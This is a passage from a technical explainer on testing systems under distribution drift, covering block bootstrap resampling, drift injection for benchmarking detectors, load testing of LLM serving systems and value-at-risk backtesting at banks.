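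For long series, resampling blocks of random length estimates how much an average varies as precisely as resampling fixed-length, non-overlapping blocks. Statisticians used to think random lengths were much less precise, because an earlier calculation had found more than twice the variance. *A Note on the Stationary Bootstrap's Variance* (Nordman, 2009) corrected that calculation. Overlapping blocks of fixed length give a more precise estimate, with two thirds the variance of either.

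### Block length and the joins between blocks

Each join between blocks loses the dependence between neighbouring conversations, because the two conversations it brings together did not follow one another in the log. In the breakdown example, where the true standard deviation is 1.2 points, moving blocks of 10 conversations would give an estimate of about 0.5 points on average. Blocks of 50 would give 1.0, and blocks of 500 would give 1.2. But a sequence made from 500-conversation blocks has only 20 of them, so the result depends heavily on which breakdowns the log happens to contain.

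Nordman gives formulas for this trade-off. Let r(k) be the covariance between two cases k steps apart, let S be the sum of r(k) over all k, positive and negative, and let G be the sum of |k|·r(k). The stationary bootstrap's estimate of n times the variance of an average then has approximately:

bias = −G/ℓ, variance = 2S²·ℓ/n

The total error is smallest when ℓ = |G/S|^(2/3) · n^(1/3). In the breakdown example, this gives blocks of about 140 conversations, nearly three times as long as a breakdown. This length is best for estimating how much an average varies, but a test of a queue may need longer blocks because a queue can take days to clear.

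Some methods, such as the tapered blocks in the software package *tsbootstrap* (2024), smooth the joins between blocks by giving less weight to values near each block's edges. This suits numbers, such as hourly counts of failures, but a conversation can't be partly in the queue. For conversations, it is simpler to cut the log at times when little carries over, such as the middle of the night.

The joins between blocks are a particular problem for systems that learn. *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models* (2026) keeps the forecasting model fixed while resampling its errors, because refitting the model to shuffled blocks would corrupt what it had learned about the order of events. If the system being tested retrains, the test has to let it do so, and the blocks should be much longer than the stretch of data it learns from.

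### When block resampling is valid without stationarity

A block bootstrap is consistent if, as the log grows, the spread of the resampled averages approaches the true spread of the average. The standard proofs require weak dependence, which means that events far apart in time are almost independent. A common measure of dependence is the mixing coefficient:

α(k) = the largest possible value of |P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)|

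Here A is any event up to some moment and B is any event at least k steps later. The coefficient must fall towards zero fast enough as k grows. As the log grows, the blocks must also get longer, so that they eventually capture the dependence. But they must grow more slowly than the log, so that the number of blocks keeps increasing. A real log has a fixed length, so a tester has to judge whether it is long enough. Ten weeks of data cut into one-week blocks give ten blocks, which is few for learning how much weeks differ.

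Stationarity makes the proofs easier, but the block bootstrap can work without it if the tester only wants an average. Tewes, Politis and Nordman (2017), in *Convolved Subsampling Estimation with Applications to Block Bootstrap*, prove consistency for weakly dependent series in which every case has the same expected value. They also require that the variance of a block's average, multiplied by the block's length, approach the same limit as the block grows, wherever it begins. Other features may change over time. For example, an assistant could fail in 3% of conversations every day, with scattered failures on weekdays and runs of failures at weekends. Any long block would contain weekdays and weekends in about the same proportion, wherever it began.

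A server that starts to break down in June violates the condition, even if the error rate stays at 3% all year. Averages vary more after June than before, so blocks drawn from the whole year would understate the variation in July.

The expected value may change too, as long as it follows a cycle. Synowiecki (2007) proved this in *Consistency and application of moving block bootstrap for non-stationary time series* for series whose distribution repeats with a fixed period. The proof also covers almost periodic series, such as those that combine a weekly cycle with one whose length is not a whole number of days. Earlier theorems excluded both because they required the variation in the expected value to die out as the series grew, but a weekly cycle persists. The cycle is harmless because it nearly cancels out within a long block. If it combines finitely many frequencies, its average over a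 block of b cases differs from its long-run average by less than C/b, where the constant C doesn't depend on where the block begins.

These results are about the overall average. Suppose most refund requests arrive on Mondays. Blocks that can begin on any day may put two Mondays side by side, or leave ten days without one. The resampled data would still give the right average error rate, but would misstate the longest queue. A cycle can also be hard to notice, as in one of Synowiecki's simulated series, where the strength of the link between neighbouring values changes in a three-step cycle that nobody could guess from a plot of the data.

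### Why resampling fails under a trend

In the worked example, the share of tool tasks rises every week, and reordering whole weeks cannot continue the rise. In week 10, the assistant gets 18 of 150 tool tasks and 17 of 850 simple questions wrong. No resampled week can exceed that week's overall error rate of 3.5%.

| Period | Share of tool tasks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
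| Week 10, the highest that a resampled week can reach | 15% | 3.5% |
| Average of resampled ten-week sequences | 10% | 3.0% |
| Weeks 11 to 20, if the trend continues | 21% | 4.1% |
| Week 20, if the trend continues | 26% | 4.6% |

The spread of the results is misleading too. The average error rates of ten-week sequences made from randomly drawn weeks have a mean of 3.0% and a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. The developers might conclude that an average above 3.3% is very unlikely, when the true average would be 4.1%. Even the worst sequence, ten copies of week 10, has an error rate of 3.5%, and the chance of drawing it is one in ten billion.

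More data with the same trend wouldn't solve the problem, because the average of a block would still depend on its date, however long the block is. A cycle, by contrast, nearly cancels out within a long block. The log contains enough tool tasks to represent week 20, and the developers could reweight them to reach a share of 26%, but they would have to choose that figure themselves.

### Repairs and their assumptions

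One repair is to draw blocks only from nearby dates, an approach known as the local block bootstrap. To fill week 6 of a new sequence, the developers would use blocks from weeks 5 to 7, so the new sequence would keep the trend. This assumes that the process is locally stationary, meaning that it changes so slowly that any short stretch is almost stationary. Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2018), in *Detecting Deviations from Second-Order Stationarity in Locally Stationary Functional Time Series*, define this for a series of T cases by rescaling time to run from 0 to 1. For every moment u, there must be a stationary series that differs from the real one at step t by no more than:

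(|t/T − u| + 1/T) × a random factor whose average size is bounded

The difference is therefore small near u and may grow further away.

To simulate future weeks, the local method uses the end of the log, where the dates are nearest. Weeks 8 to 10 average 13.9% tool tasks and a 3.4% error rate. If the trend continues, the error rate will be 3.6% in week 11, so the local method's estimate will be close, but by week 20 it will be more than a percentage point too low. The shorter window also leaves only 3,000 conversations to draw from.

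To look further ahead, the developers can fit the trend, subtract it, and resample what remains. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) estimates the trend with a smoothed average. It subtracts the smoothed average of earlier values from each new value, joins random blocks of these residuals into a new series, and smooths that series in the same way. This measures the uncertainty in the trend so far. To make scenarios, the developers would also have to extend the trend and add resampled residuals to it. *Predictive inference for locally stationary time series* (2017) uses the same idea for forecasts. It resamples the stationary series that drives a fitted model and rebuilds the data through the model. Banks use a related method, filtered historical simulation, which rescales past market movements to current volatility.

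Because the developers can't subtract a trend from a conversation, they would apply the method to the weekly share of tool tasks and then draw recorded conversations to match each simulated share.

The residuals must be stationary, and the trend must continue in the assumed form. The choice of form can change the forecast a great deal. A straight line through the ten weekly shares reaches 26% in week 20, which gives an error rate of 4.6%. The developers could just as reasonably fit a straight line to the log-odds, which keeps the share from exceeding 100%. The resulting curve stays within 0.7 points of the recorded share in every week, less than the chance variation expected among 1,000 conversations, but it reaches about 40% in week 20, which gives an error rate of 6.0%.

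If the changes follow the calendar, the developers can preserve weekly and seasonal patterns by filling each Monday in the new sequence with a past Monday and each December with a past December. This assumes that future Mondays will resemble past ones. *DynaConF* (2022) notes that a forecasting model can handle seasonality by using the day of the week as an input, but that the distribution given the day may still change because of unobserved or new causes. The method also needs data from several complete cycles. A ten-week log contains ten Mondays but at most one December, so the developers can't use it to learn how Decembers differ from one another.

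Other systems switch between a few recognisable regimes, such as normal service, an outage and a product launch. Their developers can label each stretch of the log by regime, generate a new sequence of regimes, and fill each one with blocks from the log that have the same label. This lets them make outages twice as common without changing what happens during an outage. Researchers who want to create drift can also sort the data by a feature hidden from the model.

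A result by Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, helps to explain why matching regimes works. They measure how well a weighted past represents the next case by a quantity called the discrepancy:

disc(q) = the largest value, over the models considered, of (expected loss on the next case, given the past) − Σ qₜ · (expected loss on case t, given what came before it)

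Here qₜ is the weight on past case t. In their example, a process moves around a ring of numbered positions, going up or down by one at each step with probabilities that depend on its position. If all past steps get equal weight, the discrepancy is generally above zero, because the steps began at different positions. The discrepancy is exactly zero if only the steps that began at the process's present position get weight.

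This works because the process behaves the same way whenever it returns to a position. Resampling by regime relies on the same assumption. If the company has hired more staff since the last product launch, the recorded launches may be a poor guide to the next one. A regime that has never occurred has no blocks to resample.

### Why the log alone cannot bound the future

All these repairs depend on assumptions about the future, as would any better form of resampling. Two processes can assign the same probability to every possible log up to the end of week 10 and differ afterwards. For example, a shop might keep its 60-day return period in one process but shorten it to 30 days at the start of week 11 in the other, without telling anyone beforehand. Any method that uses only the log will produce the same scenarios in both cases, and those scenarios can't be right for both if the two futures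 need different answers. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links the past to the future and excludes one of the two processes.

Even stationarity can be too weak an assumption to ensure that past data show what is likely to come next. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (2008) describes a process with states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step it has a one-half chance of returning to state 0 and producing the letter a. Otherwise, it moves up one state and produces b or c. One of these two letters is always twice as likely as the other, but which one depends on the state the process is in. With a suitable starting distribution, the process is stationary. But when it reaches state 12 for the first time, nothing it has produced so far shows whether b or c is more likely there. The process will keep reaching new states forever, though more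 and more rarely.

That process is also ergodic, which means that one sufficiently long record reveals all its frequencies. But nobody can say in advance how long the record must be. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) explains that when a process is known only to be stationary and ergodic, there is no guaranteed speed at which observed frequencies approach the true ones.

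The shortage of information is worse when the process is not stationary. In *Auto-Regressive Approximations to Non-Stationary Time Series, with Inference and Applications*, Ding and Zhou (2021) predict each value from earlier ones, using coefficients that may change at every step. A single record of the process gives fewer equations than unknown coefficients, so they assume that the process changes smoothly.

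This argument applies to every forecast, including those that nobody hesitates to use. A tester can still use scenarios without a guarantee, but should state the linking assumption so others can dispute it or check it against later data.

### A bound that includes the cost of drift

Barber and colleagues show how such an assumption can enter a guarantee as a number. The coverage gap is the amount by which the chance that a range contains the true value falls short of the promised figure, such as 90%. For any data, exchangeable or not, they prove that:

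coverage gap ≤ Σ wᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

- wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much past case i influences the width of the range. The tester fixes the weights in advance, usually by date. They are not importance weights, which depend on what a case contains.
- Z is the whole sequence of past cases followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new case and case i swapped.
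- d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves the distribution unchanged and the gap is zero. If the cases are independent but their distribution drifts, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. The tester can lower the bound by giving old cases small weights, but this reduces the effective sample size and usually widens the range. If every weight is zero, the gap is zero, but the range includes every possible value.

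Suppose the developers predict how many minutes each conversation will take, with 90% ranges. Assume the conversations are independent and each kind takes as long as it did before. They give every conversation from week 10 a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. If the trend continues, the share of tool tasks will be 1.1 points higher in week 11 than in week 10. The distance is 0.011 and the gap is at most 2.2 points, so coverage is at least about 88%. By week 20, the share will be 11 points higher than in week 10. The gap could be as large as 22 points, so guaranteed coverage falls to 68%.

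Actual coverage may be much better than that. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that compares only the distributions of prediction errors. If customers start asking about different products but the model's errors stay about the same, the tighter bound hardly changes.

The paper works out the bound for two simple patterns of change, using weights that shrink by a factor ρ with each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most ε per case, the gap is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If the distribution changed abruptly k cases ago and has been constant since, the gap is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, the bound for an abrupt change is 100 percentage points immediately afterward, which guarantees nothing, but it falls to 37 points after 100 cases and to less than one point after 500.

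The weights also raised coverage in the paper's experiments. In a simulation with steady drift, coverage rose from 83.8% to 88.8%. With the electricity records in their true order, it rose from 85.2% to 89.0%, and the ranges were about 7% wider.

The distances in the bound depend on the distribution of the new case, which the log does not contain. Barber and colleagues think that a rough idea of the drift, such as that it is gradual, will usually be enough to choose good weights. They write that if the new case comes from a distribution nothing like the past, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. They leave open whether a tester could use the data to tell when the gap is likely to be large.

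## Experiments in which drift is put into real data on purpose

Suppose the developers of the support assistant have a drift detector, a program that monitors the assistant's error rate and raises an alarm when it seems to have changed. They want to know how soon the detector would raise an alarm after the shop shortened its return period, and how often it would raise a false one. To measure either, they need to know when the change began, which is seldom known for natural data. Souza and colleagues point out that with most public data sets, nobody is sure whether the distribution changed at all, let alone when or how. Noisy data or a poorly fitted model can also lower accuracy, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the distribution changed.

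To test a drift detector, researchers often inject drift by introducing a change into real data at a moment they choose. They could instead retrain the model at every alarm and see whether its predictions improve. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) object that the result depends on both the detector and how well the model adapts, and that it doesn't show whether an alarm came late.

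### Sorting, relabelling and switching

The simplest way to inject drift without altering any case is to sort the data by a feature that the model can't see:

1. Remove one feature from the data, such as the product that each customer asked about.
2. Group the cases by the value of that feature.
3. Shuffle the cases within each group, so that no other change remains.
4. Present the groups one after another, for example all the conversations about phones and then all those about laptops.

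A feature whose values have no natural order usually produces abrupt changes, while one with ordered values, such as the customer's age, can produce an incremental change. Souza and colleagues think the method suits separate observations, such as insects that fly past a sensor, better than series in which each value develops from the last, such as electricity prices. The researcher knows when each change happens but doesn't fully control its type. For example, if laptop questions are harder than phone questions that look the same to the model, the result includes concept shift.

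Souza and colleagues also list three constructions that alter the cases themselves. Researchers can swap two classes, so that every case labelled "refund" becomes "exchange" and vice versa. They can merge the two classes, so that both become "return". Or they can switch features, moving the values of feature 1 into feature 2, those of feature 2 into feature 3, and so on, while leaving the labels unchanged. Swapping or merging classes produces concept shift, because only the labels change.

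### Shuffling first, then changing the data

A natural stream may already contain drift that nobody knows about, and an alarm caused by it would count as false. Cerqueira and colleagues remove such drift before they inject their own:

1. Shuffle the whole stream.
2. Pick a random moment for the change to start, between 50% and 80% of the way through.
3. Transform every case after that moment. For a gradual change that starts at case s and takes w cases, transform case t with probability (t − s)/w until the change is complete.
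4. Repeat with a new shuffle and a new starting point, 50 times for each data set and type of change.

The experiments use four transformations. The first drops some of the cases in one class. The second relabels one class as another. The third rearranges all the features in a fixed random order. The fourth drops every case in which a chosen feature exceeds its earlier median.

The researchers tested 14 detectors on seven real data sets of 8,563 to 100,000 cases, including electricity prices, weather records and gas-sensor readings. The model was a decision tree that predicted each case and then learned from it, and most of the detectors monitored its errors. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of the change and a cutoff set 500 to 2,500 cases after the change was complete, depending on the data set. For each data set, the researchers chose the detectors' settings using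 the other six, so that no detector was tuned on the data used to score it.

The F1 score here combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of changes detected. A perfect detector would score 1. These are the average scores of five of the detectors for abrupt changes:

| Detector | Cases filtered by a feature | Features rearranged | Class made rarer | Class relabelled |
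|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GMA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ABCD(X), which watches only inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD did well more consistently than the other detectors, but they still scored poorly on everything except rearranged features. GMA caught nearly every change because it raised alarms constantly, and at most about one in twelve alarms was correct. Gradual changes were harder for most detectors. STEPD's recall on filtered cases, for example, fell from 0.36 to 0.19.

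Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors without access to labels do better on changes in the features than on changes in the labels. ABCD(X) is an exception when cases are filtered, even though filtering removes about half the range of a feature. Its score of 0.98 when every feature was rearranged at once probably reflects how drastic that change is. For the support assistant, the closest match to a shorter return period is the relabelled class, where the best score was 0.37. The experiment also made detection easier than it would be for a support service, because the detectors that monitor errors received the correct label right after each prediction. A support service may wait weeks for a complaint, or never find out that a reply was wrong.

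### The case against popular test streams

Shuffling does solve one problem with natural data. In many popular streams, the next label tends to be the same as the last. Souza and colleagues compared a rule that simply repeats the last label with naive Bayes, a standard classifier, combined with the drift detector DDM:

| Data set | Repeat the last label | Naive Bayes with DDM |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 85.3% | 81.2% |
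| Forest cover | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Poker hands | 74.5% | 62.0% |

The rule ignores the inputs and still does best every time. If the electricity labels were independent, it would be right only about 51% of the time. A method could therefore do well on these streams by exploiting runs of equal labels, without adapting to drift. The poker data shouldn't drift, since every hand from a full deck is equally likely at any time. The rule scores 43% on the hands in their original order, but the popular version of the data has a different order that nobody has explained.

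Souza and colleagues object to simulated drift mainly because researchers may choose data, knowingly or not, that confirm what they hoped to find. They show how easily this happens with real data. DDM beat a rival detector, CUSUM, on one set of three streams, performed about equally on a second set of three, and lost on a third. Researchers who inject drift have even more freedom, because they also choose the change. Cerqueira and colleagues reduce that freedom by picking the starting point, the class and the feature at random, but they still choose the four transformations.

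Shuffling also makes the data much more stable than the data a detector will process in use. In *OEBench*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran several learning methods on room occupancy and Beijing air quality data, in the original order and then shuffled. The error jumped repeatedly in the original order but fell steadily after shuffling. A false-alarm rate measured on a shuffled stream therefore probably underestimates the rate in a service with weekly cycles and runs of failures.

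### How synthetic streams differ from real ones

Diao and colleagues also compared 55 real streams with six popular generators, programs that produce artificial streams with built-in drift. In 80% of the real streams, their detectors found drift between more than a tenth of the pairs of neighbouring time windows. In 90% of the real streams, more than 2% of the cases were outliers, and in 40%, more than 5% of the cases had missing values. The generated streams had no missing values, far fewer outliers and less drift, and the amount of drift varied little between generators.

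The drift figures for the real streams are rough because nobody knows the true amount, so Diao and colleagues had to check their measure on artificial data with known changes. When they raised the number of changes in the inputs from 3 to 15, the measure rose only from 0.289 to 0.356. It put the streams in the right order, but it can't show how much more drift one stream has than another.

The learning methods also performed differently on generated and real streams. Boosted decision trees did well on the generated streams, but no method was best on all the real ones. On Beijing's air quality, the trees had a mean squared error of 0.498, compared with 0.166 for a plain neural network. Diao and colleagues conclude that results from synthetic streams are heavily biased. The air-quality result, their most striking example, is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the task is to predict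 a number and none of the six generators includes such a task. On the three real classification streams they studied most closely, the trees beat the plain network twice and lost once.

This comparison is only indirectly relevant to injected drift, because the generators produce entirely synthetic cases. Cerqueira and colleagues use real cases, with their awkward distributions and related features, and add only the change artificially.

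### What known ground truth is worth

Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling removes the data's structure over time, and they want to improve this. They defend the method by arguing that knowing where the drift starts lets them count missed changes and false alarms directly, which natural data don't allow. They also tested the error-based detectors on three generators and found broadly the same ranking, with SEED, STEPD and ABCD usually on top.

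That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because neither the shuffled nor the generated streams have cycles or runs, and the ranking could still change on data that do. There were also exceptions, such as ABCD, which scored 0.57 for abrupt changes from one generator and 0.07 from another. The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of generator. Page–Hinkley, a detector that the paper calls ineffective at any setting, scored at most 0.06 on relabelled electricity data with four of the five models tested, but 0.78 with the fifth.

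Injected drift is most informative when a detector fails. A detector that misses a large, clean change in a stable stream will probably miss the same change among the cycles and noise of a real service. Success shows only that the detector can notice that change in easy conditions. A stream without injected drift can show how accurate a system stayed through real events, but not whether any particular alarm was justified.

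Souza and colleagues tried to get real data with a known cause of drift by controlling the conditions in which they recorded it. They built an optical sensor that recognises flying insects by their wing beats, which depend on temperature. Over about three months, they recorded around a million flights by 17 species in chambers where they set the temperature between 20 and 40 °C. Few developers could control their customers' conditions in this way. An easier compromise, which Souza and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė, is to test a model on many reordered versions of a data stream, keeping neighbouring cases together much as in a block bootstrap.

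### Resampled load

Capacity tests of a serving system, the hardware and software that run a model for many users at once, also require a choice between recorded and constructed data. The system's speed is easy to measure, so the main doubt is whether the test requests resemble real ones. Their timing matters as well as their number, because a burst can create a queue, as it did for the staff who correct the assistant's mistakes.

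The usual way to build a test load is to take arrival times from one source and request lengths from another. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method and compares its assumptions with 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. The paper measures burstiness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap, and equals 1 if requests arrive independently at a constant rate. In the real data, the coefficient was often above 1 and changed over time. Requests to one large model came in bursts on Monday and Tuesday but were steady by Thursday.

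Lengths also changed during the day. For one model, inputs were 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, while outputs were 18% shorter. This matters because reading an input and writing an output put different loads on the system. A test that draws lengths at random from the whole day loses this pattern, even if every length is real.

Most of the bursts and shifts came from a few large clients, while most clients behaved predictably. Xiang and colleagues therefore model each client separately and add the results together. They report that this predicts a system's performance more accurately than the naive method. They also cite earlier cloud computing research, which found that naively generated loads are easier to serve than real ones, so a company that planned with naive loads would buy too little capacity.

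*BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) records 10.31 million requests to OpenAI models over 213 days, from a regional provider with more than 3,000 users. Chat traffic followed the working day and week, but requests from other software came in irregular bursts. Wang and colleagues replayed 2,000 requests of each type on a single GPU and compared the results with those from a much less bursty load, based on Microsoft's records of small cloud programs. All the loads averaged 0.326 requests a second. They found that the cloud-program load did not accurately reflect how the system performs on language-model traffic, where bursts filled its memory and made requests fail.

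To reach that rate, they sped up their record tenfold. Their second method fits a distribution to the gaps between arrivals in each 20-minute period and generates new arrivals from it. *FineServe* (2026) also supports both replay and generation, for services that run several models. Speeding up a record leaves its coefficient of variation unchanged, so using this method means assuming that a busier service would be just as bursty. That is plausible if the same large clients send more requests, but many new, independent customers would tend to make traffic smoother.

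AI agents make capacity harder to predict, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, each with a longer input than the last. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) prepared four large models for use, first with public records of agent traffic and then with sessions they had captured by running agents on the models themselves. With the captured sessions, performance began to degrade at about half the load it had with the public records, and each GPU's throughput was about 60% as high. They attribute the gap mainly to the workloads, since reply length and session shape depend on the model that produced them.

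The captured sessions came from benchmark tasks, so they weren't real traffic either. Gretz and colleagues compared them with about 2.2 million requests from four days of typical agent use of one of the models, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. For input lengths, the distance from the real traffic was 0.135 to 0.161 for the four captured workloads and 0.223 for a public one. The captured workloads were also closer in output length, but none matched the real traffic on its own.

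Gretz and colleagues created a heavy load from a small number of sessions by replaying copies of each one. They added markers to stop the system from reusing stored computations across copies, because that reuse would have made the test too easy.

Replay also makes sessions more uniform than they are in practice. At the 95th percentile, a replayed session used at most 1.18 times as many input tokens as the original. When agents redid the same tasks from scratch, that ratio reached 4.98. Replay kept the load steady partly because it reused recorded tool results and usually forced the model to call the same tools. This is useful for comparing two configurations under the same load, but a service sized only from replays may have too little capacity for the longest sessions.

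The captured sessions also exposed a fault in the system's router. Every session began with the same tool definitions, about 17,000 tokens long. The router gave priority to servers that had already processed that opening, so it sent most of the traffic to a few servers and left the rest almost idle. The public records could not expose this fault because no two sessions in them shared an opening. Gretz and colleagues fixed it before launch by having the router count tokens exactly instead of estimating them.

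## Backtests: scenarios built from the past, compared with what came next

A backtest checks scenarios against changes that really happened. The tester picks a past date, builds a scenario set from the data recorded up to then, and compares it with what followed. Researchers can instead inject drift that they choose themselves into a data stream, which lets them know when the change began.

The support assistant's developers could go back to the end of week 5 and try to predict week 10:

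| | Share of tool tasks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of weeks 1 to 5 | 7.2% | 2.7% |
| Week 5, the highest that a resampled week can reach | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Straight line through weeks 1 to 5, extended to week 10 | 15% | 3.5% |
| What happened in week 10 | 15% | 3.5% |

The resampled weeks fall short of what happened, and the straight line matches it exactly. But the log contains only one rise, and the backtest shows only that it lasted until week 10, so the developers have little basis for extending the line to week 20. Backtests starting from week 4 or week 6 would mostly test the same rise again.

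The developers could not have concluded even that much from the error rates alone. In a week of 1,000 conversations, an error rate of 3.5% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so they could not tell it apart from 2.9%. The share of tool tasks has a standard error of 1.1 points, so 15% is clearly different from 9.4%. Developers can check a forecast of the mix of inputs with a much shorter log than they need to check a forecast of the failures.

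Later knowledge can easily spoil a backtest. The developers must use only what they had at the end of week 5, which excludes complaints that arrived afterwards about earlier replies. They must also choose the method before comparing its results with what came next. If they try twenty block lengths and keep the one that fits week 10 best, the good fit is weak evidence that the method will fit week 20.

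Making more sequences from the same log does not add any changes to those it already contains. Investors have the same problem because they have only one market history to test a trading strategy on. *Fake data can help backtesters, up to a point*, a comment piece in the financial trade press, notes that investors have long used bootstrapping to make alternative histories, and that some now use machine learning to generate them. The machine learning models still learn from that one history, so they may be a poor guide when a market suddenly changes behavior.

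### Historical simulation in banks

Banks have the longest record of comparing resampled scenarios with later results. Every day, a large bank estimates its value at risk, often as the loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is a breach, and a sound estimate should produce two or three breaches in a year of about 250 trading days.

The usual method is historical simulation. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2015), in *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors*, describe how a typical large bank did it in the late 1990s:

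1. Collect the daily changes in the prices, interest rates and exchange rates that affect the portfolio, for example over the past 1,000 days.
2. Apply each day's changes to today's portfolio and calculate the gain or loss.
3. Sort the 1,000 results and take the tenth worst as the value at risk.

The method applies past market changes to today's portfolio, much as replay gives past conversations to a new model. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, which is useful because extreme days are more common in markets than a normal distribution implies. But its estimate can never exceed the loss on the worst day in its window.

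Historical simulation also gives every past day the same weight, which in effect assumes that the days are independent draws from one distribution. But real markets have calm and turbulent periods. *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) illustrates the problem with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. With a 250-day window, the 1% value at risk is the third-worst daily result. The crash became the worst result, so the old second-worst became the third-worst. The old second-worst and third-worst results were almost equal, so the estimate for a portfolio of US shares hardly changed the day after the crash.

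One remedy is age-weighting, which gives each day λ times the weight of the day after it, with λ slightly below 1, so recent days count for more. The newest day has a weight of just over 1% when λ = 0.99 and just over 3% when λ = 0.97. Either weight is enough for a single very bad day to set the 1% estimate, and after the crash the estimate rose at once to the size of the crash. The drawback is a smaller effective sample size, about 169 days when λ = 0.99 and 66 when λ = 0.97.

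Pritsker then looked at the opposite portfolio, a bet that share prices would fall. It made a huge gain on the day of the crash, and the age-weighted estimate did not rise, even though prices were swinging violently and the portfolio could easily lose money the next day. The estimate rose only after the portfolio lost money over the next two days, as prices partly recovered. Both methods use only the worst results, so a large gain does not raise their estimates of risk.

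### How long a slow estimate can go unnoticed

To measure how often the estimates miss a rise in risk, Pritsker used GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility. The variance of tomorrow's return, h, depends on today's variance and today's return, r:

h(t+1) = a₀ + a₁·r(t)² + b₁·h(t)

If h is at its long-run average, it rises after any day when the return is more than one standard deviation from zero in either direction, which is 32% of days if shocks are normally distributed. Historical simulation, with or without age-weighting, can raise its estimate only after a loss beyond the current estimate, which happens on 1% of days if that estimate is correct. So on about 31% of days, the risk rises without a rise in the estimate.

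Most of these missed rises are small. They average about 7% for the exchange rates Pritsker studied, but several can occur in a row before a large enough loss arrives. He fitted the model to dollar exchange rates from 1973 to 1997 and simulated 200 years of daily data for each currency, so he knew the true value at risk each day. The estimates were typically off by about a quarter of the true value. In one two-year stretch for the British pound, the true value exceeded the historical-simulation estimate by between 40% and 100% for about ten weeks. The best age-weighted version also fell behind by at least 20% in four episodes, each lasting five weeks or more.

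All these methods would probably have passed an ordinary backtest. Losses exceeded the estimates on 1.5% of days, not far from the intended 1%, because days when the estimate was too high largely offset days when it was too low. A stricter test checks whether these breaches cluster, as they should if an estimate stays too low for weeks. The errors in the estimates were very persistent, with a correlation of about 0.95 from one day to the next, but breaches are too rare to show much of this persistence. For the best age-weighted version, the correlation between breaches on nearby days was only about 0.015, and Pritsker calculated that a tester would need 37 years of daily data to detect it.

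He recommends testing such methods on artificial data, where the true risk is known. This has the same advantage and drawback as injecting drift.

### Filtered historical simulation

In filtered historical simulation, the bank adjusts past days to the present level of volatility before it resamples them:

1. Estimate the volatility on each past day i, written σ(i).
2. Divide each past return x(i) by σ(i). The results are called residuals.
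3. Draw residuals at random and multiply each by today's volatility, σ(t).

Scenario return = x(i) · σ(t)/σ(i)

A fall of 2% on a day when volatility was 1% becomes a fall of 6% if volatility is now 3%. A scenario can therefore be worse than any day in the window. To simulate several days ahead, the bank updates the volatility after each draw, so one large movement makes the next days more volatile. This works like subtracting a trend before resampling, except that the filter removes changes in the size of the movements instead of changes in their average.

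The method assumes that the residuals come from the same distribution at every date, even though the returns do not. With several markets, the bank usually draws whole dates, which keeps movements from the same day together. This also assumes that the correlations between markets do not change. Pritsker compared the first and second halves of the period from 1973 to 1986 for ten exchange rates, and rejected the hypothesis that the correlation was unchanged for 86 of 90 coefficients. Drawing from a period with different correlations could make a risky position look hedged.

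Pritsker also tested the method's estimates of the 1% value at risk over ten days under nearly perfect conditions, with the correct volatility model and two years (500 days) of simulated data. The method understated the risk about two thirds of the time, by about 10% on average, probably because 500 days contain too few extreme shocks. A ten-day path has about a 4% chance of at least one shock beyond the most extreme residuals on record, and such paths matter most for a 1% estimate. Pritsker calls these results preliminary and notes that the method's inventors had found that it overstated risk on real portfolios.

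A faster reaction also has a drawback. Clearing houses use these models to decide how much collateral traders must deposit. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy point out that a more responsive model requires more collateral when conditions worsen, which further strains traders' cash.

### The breaches of 2007 and 2008

The financial crisis was an unplanned backtest of banks' risk estimates. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared daily value-at-risk estimates with trading results at five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Three of the five used standard historical simulation. Losses were meant to exceed the estimates on 1% of days. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no such breaches. From then on, breaches occurred on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, 5% at another and 10% at the last.

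Over the two periods together, four of the five banks had breach rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, but nearly all the breaches came in the crisis. A tester who only counted breaches over the whole record would have found nothing wrong with those four banks' estimates.

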